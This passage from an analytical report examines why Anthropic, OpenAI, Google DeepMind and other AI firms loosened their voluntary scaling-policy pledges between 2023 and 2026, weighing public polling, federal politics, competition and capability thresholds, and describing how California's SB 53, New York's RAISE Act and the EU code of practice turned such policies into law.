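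Comparing a company with its own past avoids part of this difficulty. Altman said in 2015, the year OpenAI began, that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, according to the Future of Life Institute's collection of leaders' statements. OpenAI published its scaling policy in 2023. His worry may help explain why OpenAI wrote a policy when Apple did not, but it cannot explain why the policy appeared in 2023 rather than 2018. Better models or public alarm could explain that timing.

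## Whether pledges weakened when pressure fell

If public alarm caused the 2023 pledges, we would expect companies to have loosened them once the alarm faded, but polls give conflicting evidence on whether it did.

### Whether people stopped worrying

Concern about AI in daily life has not faded in Pew's surveys. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited has stayed between 50% and 52% since the summer of 2023. Shifts in two age groups offset each other. The share fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026 among people aged 50 to 64, and rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30. Pew's 2025 survey also found that concern had dropped 9 points among Republicans since 2023 and had grown among Democrats. Republican politicians' supporters were therefore less worried in 2025 than two years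 earlier, although half were still more concerned than excited.

Other questions do show a dip in concern. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The share very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% in late 2024 (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*). It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June (YouGov, 2025).

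| Share of Americans | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% in April, 43% in November | 36% in November–December | 37% in March, 43% in June | – |

YouGov's question about extinction matters most for scaling policies, because extinction is among the harms their designers feared. Concern about it fell ten points in about twenty months, then rose most of the way back by the following summer. YouGov's samples in late 2024 and June 2025 had about 1,100 people each, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so the difference between 36% and 37% is within the margin of error. The ten-point drop is too large to be chance. Public concern therefore had a small, brief lull in the winter of 2024–25 and the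 following spring.

Few of the voters who worried about AI treated it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters taken in May and June 2026. 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. A politician could safely ignore a group that small. Without answers to the same questions from 2023, nobody can say whether that group had shrunk since.

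Attention varied far more than opinion did. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the views on safety researchers' resignation posts. Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, which warned that "the world is in peril", drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon's post that September passed 100 million within days. The counts cover different lengths of time, and posts can spread for arbitrary reasons. Still, Sharma's warning came in the same month that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it got about a sixth as many views as Leike's post.

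The evidence on news and searches is more limited. Techdirt's *2024* (2024), a hostile account of what it calls "AI panic", says the panic both peaked and declined in 2024. According to the forum post *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" grew steadily except for a jump from 5 June to 1 August 2025. That jump began and ended so abruptly that it looks more like a data error than a change in public feeling.

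Businesses also expressed more concern about AI. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that 9.8% of the company annual reports it examined mentioned AI as a risk in 2023, 30.4% in 2024 and 41.2% in 2025. Companies write these reports for investors, so the rise is weak evidence of voters' concern, but it shows that AI risk was still getting attention.

### Where political support went

Support in Washington and London for acting on these worries fell much more than the worries themselves did. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Three weeks later, at the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. The same week, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

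Federal politicians then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Voters had not asked for this. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% thought it had done too much. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by October 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. He had resisted a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. About eight in ten people thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half or slightly fewer said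 the same of competing with China.

The threat of a federal law receded in 2025, but AI companies in San Francisco faced new state and European laws. The EU's rules for the most powerful models began to apply in August 2025. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, but he signed a milder one a year later. New York followed in December 2025.

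### What became of each pledge

The sorting below involves some judgement, particularly where a company kept the wording of a promise and arguably missed its purpose.

| Pledge | Outcome | Date | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments of July 2023 | Partly kept | End of 2024 | The first seven signatories had public evidence for 69% of the items |
| OpenAI's fifth of its computing power | Never carried out, according to former staff | By winter 2023–24 | Managers routinely refused the team's requests for chips |
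| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Kept | May 2025 | Anthropic switched them on without proof that its model was dangerous |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Weakened, then dropped | October 2024; February 2026 | Ordinary competition became a sufficient excuse, and later the promise itself went |
| OpenAI's limits on releasing models | Weakened | April 2025 | OpenAI added an exception for careless rivals |
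| OpenAI's tracking of persuasion | Dropped, then partly restored because of new laws | April 2025; May 2026 | A separate compliance document covers harmful manipulation |
| OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical | Arguably kept | August 2026 | OpenAI paused many jobs on Astra and continued others under new rules |
| Google DeepMind's safety framework | Kept, with an exception added | May 2024; February 2025 | It published before the Seoul summit and later tied some measures to what rivals do |
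| Seoul pledge: Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | Kept | February 2025 | All three published policies around the deadline |
| Seoul pledge: xAI | Kept late and weakened | August 2025 | The final policy left out the draft's capability thresholds |
| Seoul pledge: Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu | Never carried out | February 2025 | They published no policy by the deadline or afterwards |
| Sharing test results with the US government | Made compulsory, then voluntary again | October 2023; January 2025 | Trump rescinded the order that required it |
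| Publishing a scaling policy | Made law | January 2026 | California's SB 53 took effect |

Precise promises look worse than vague ones in the table because a company that names a threshold must eventually meet it, rewrite it or be caught missing it. The White House commitments remain intact partly because they require little of the companies. For example, nobody has needed to rewrite the promise to build AI for society's greatest challenges, because nobody can say what would break it.

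### The dates side by side

By a rough count, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind loosened their scaling policies, the three oldest, once before Trump took office and five times between then and the day Anthropic dropped its pause promise. The policies had been in force for a combined 37 months in the first period and 39 months in the second. The first change came in October 2024, when Anthropic widened its escape clause. The later changes came from Google DeepMind in February 2025, Anthropic in March and May, OpenAI in April, and Anthropic again in February 2026.

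We would expect this pattern if federal pressure had been keeping the policies from weakening. But there are only six events, the count stops on the day of the largest loosening, and several of these revisions also tightened other parts of the policies. Google DeepMind's February version, for instance, was stricter overall.

Four of the five also came between February and May 2025, when concern about extinction was at or near its lowest. Fading public concern is therefore a better explanation than Pew's flat series suggests. But managers plausibly rewrote their companies' technical documents because they noticed that fewer reporters were asking questions and that no federal official was likely to object. It is hard to believe that they did so because worry about extinction had slipped from 43% to 37%.

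Several dates do not fit either kind of pressure:

- OpenAI was refusing its alignment team's requests for chips in the winter of 2023–24, when public alarm was high and officials were busy.
- Anthropic widened its escape clause under Biden, before the election that changed federal policy.
- Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first policies within weeks of Trump's rescinding the executive order.
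- Anthropic switched on expensive safeguards in May 2025, during or just after the lull.
- Google DeepMind tightened its security standard in April 2026 without even a press release.
- OpenAI halted training runs in the summer of 2026, before the September surge.

A company's distance from its own thresholds explains the loosening better than falling pressure does. Each company loosened a promise that had required almost nothing at first and was about to become demanding. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard days or weeks before having to meet it. OpenAI rewrote its framework when it expected its models to soon be capable of severe harm. Google DeepMind added its exception weeks before Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for cyberattacks. xAI dropped its draft's thresholds a month after Grok 4 exceeded one. Anthropic dropped the pause promise on 24 February 2026 and told investors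 on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI research.

Models kept improving during both the surge and the lull, so this explanation does not depend on the public mood. It does not explain why a company near a threshold sometimes adds the required safeguards and sometimes rewrites the requirement. Anthropic did both in the same month, adding filters it could afford and narrowing a security requirement it thought unrealistic. Outside pressure could easily affect that choice, since rewriting a requirement is more embarrassing when people are watching.

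### Other reasons to loosen a promise

Companies most often cite competition as their reason for weakening their pledges, and the pledge texts support this. Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all adopted or widened exceptions that depend on what other developers do. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite went further, turning the weaker safeguards from an exception into the default.

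But the same companies were already competing hard when they made the promises in 2023, so competition can explain the change only if competitive conditions changed too. They did, as more companies, including DeepSeek, came close to the frontier and a federal law to bind them all became less likely. A company can more easily bear the burden of a promise when it expects its rivals to face the same burden soon.

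The infeasibility of some safeguards explains less of the weakening. No company can yet stop the most capable states from stealing its models, so Anthropic had a real reason to withdraw a promise that implied it would. OpenAI did not have that reason, because it had the chips it had promised, and Mistral could have written a safety policy in a few weeks. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic's 2026 policy removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with its references to cyber operations, without explaining why. They guess that the company no longer thought these likely to cause a catastrophe.

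Poor drafting, by contrast, rarely made a company weaken a promise, but it let companies neglect one without anyone being sure they had. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* notes that officials gave the same commitments to companies with very different businesses, so some firms that mostly do not develop models promised to protect model weights. It also argues that voluntary measures are less likely to succeed when they need companies to act together, because they do little to move markets or reorganise supply chains. Even a well-meaning signatory could fail to keep a promise that depended on its suppliers.

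The explanation that pledges weakened because their supporters left fits two cases well. OpenAI's computing promise lost its strongest defender when Sutskever lost his influence, and Inflection's Seoul pledge came after Suleyman had gone. The explanation fits Anthropic badly, because the founders were still there in 2026 and Karnofsky, who had helped design scaling policies, led the rewrite. Supporters also sometimes join a company. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Christiano, the main designer of scaling policies, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee on 9 September 2026. OpenAI's second pause began less than two weeks later, which is too soon to credit him with it.

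None of these pledges carried a penalty. Because that was as true in 2023 as in 2026, it cannot explain why companies loosened their promises when they did, though it made loosening them easier. Williams and Freund think the old pause promise did carry a penalty of a kind, because releasing a dangerous model in spite of it would have drawn public scrutiny and possibly regulators. Anthropic avoided that penalty by withdrawing the promise first.

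### How safety policies became law

Anthropic says voluntary standards like its own helped inform the new laws in California, New York and the EU. The laws require the most visible part of a scaling policy, the document itself.

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their safeguards, how they secure model weights and how they manage the dangers of models used only by their own staff. The law counts an incident as a catastrophe if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

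Three provisions bind the company to what it has written:

1. it must implement and comply with its own framework;
2. if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days;
3. it must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance or about how it manages catastrophic risk.

The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, whereas the voluntary pledges carried no such penalty. The amount is still small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model.

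The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days.

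Neither state sets a limit on how dangerous a model can be. Suppose two companies test whether their models can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The first has promised to hold back any model that succeeds in at least 5 of 100 trials, and the second any model that succeeds in at least 80. Both models succeed in 20, and both companies release them. Only the first company has broken California's law. A company that promises more takes on more legal risk, so its lawyers have a reason to recommend a higher threshold or looser wording.

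Companies can also put their promises and their legally enforceable commitments in separate documents. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its scaling policy, to meet its statutory duties, and that OpenAI has a similar second document. This lets a company set ambitious goals in one document without risking a fine for missing them. The better-known policy may therefore not be the one a court would enforce, although the ban on misleading statements could still apply to what the company says about it.

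SB 53 does not stop a company from lowering its standards openly. Anthropic removed its pause promise less than eight weeks after the law took effect, and published a long justification. Even if the promise had been part of its legal framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text with a justification.

Legislators understandably left the thresholds to companies. Even Anthropic, with some of the best-equipped testers in the industry, could not say for certain whether its models had crossed its own thresholds, and a number fixed in a statute might have been wrong within a year. SB 53 still bars the companies it covers from the worst outcomes in the table, which are publishing nothing, as Mistral did, and quietly ignoring what they have published.

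The European code of practice, published in July 2025, gives officials more say over how strict companies' limits are. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the EU's AI Act requires every provider of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, state and justify which levels they consider acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. They give their full framework to the EU's AI Office but need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to control the risk, so outsiders may learn less than they do in California. Each company still proposes its own limits, but officials can tell it that they are too loose. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the act's rules for these models.
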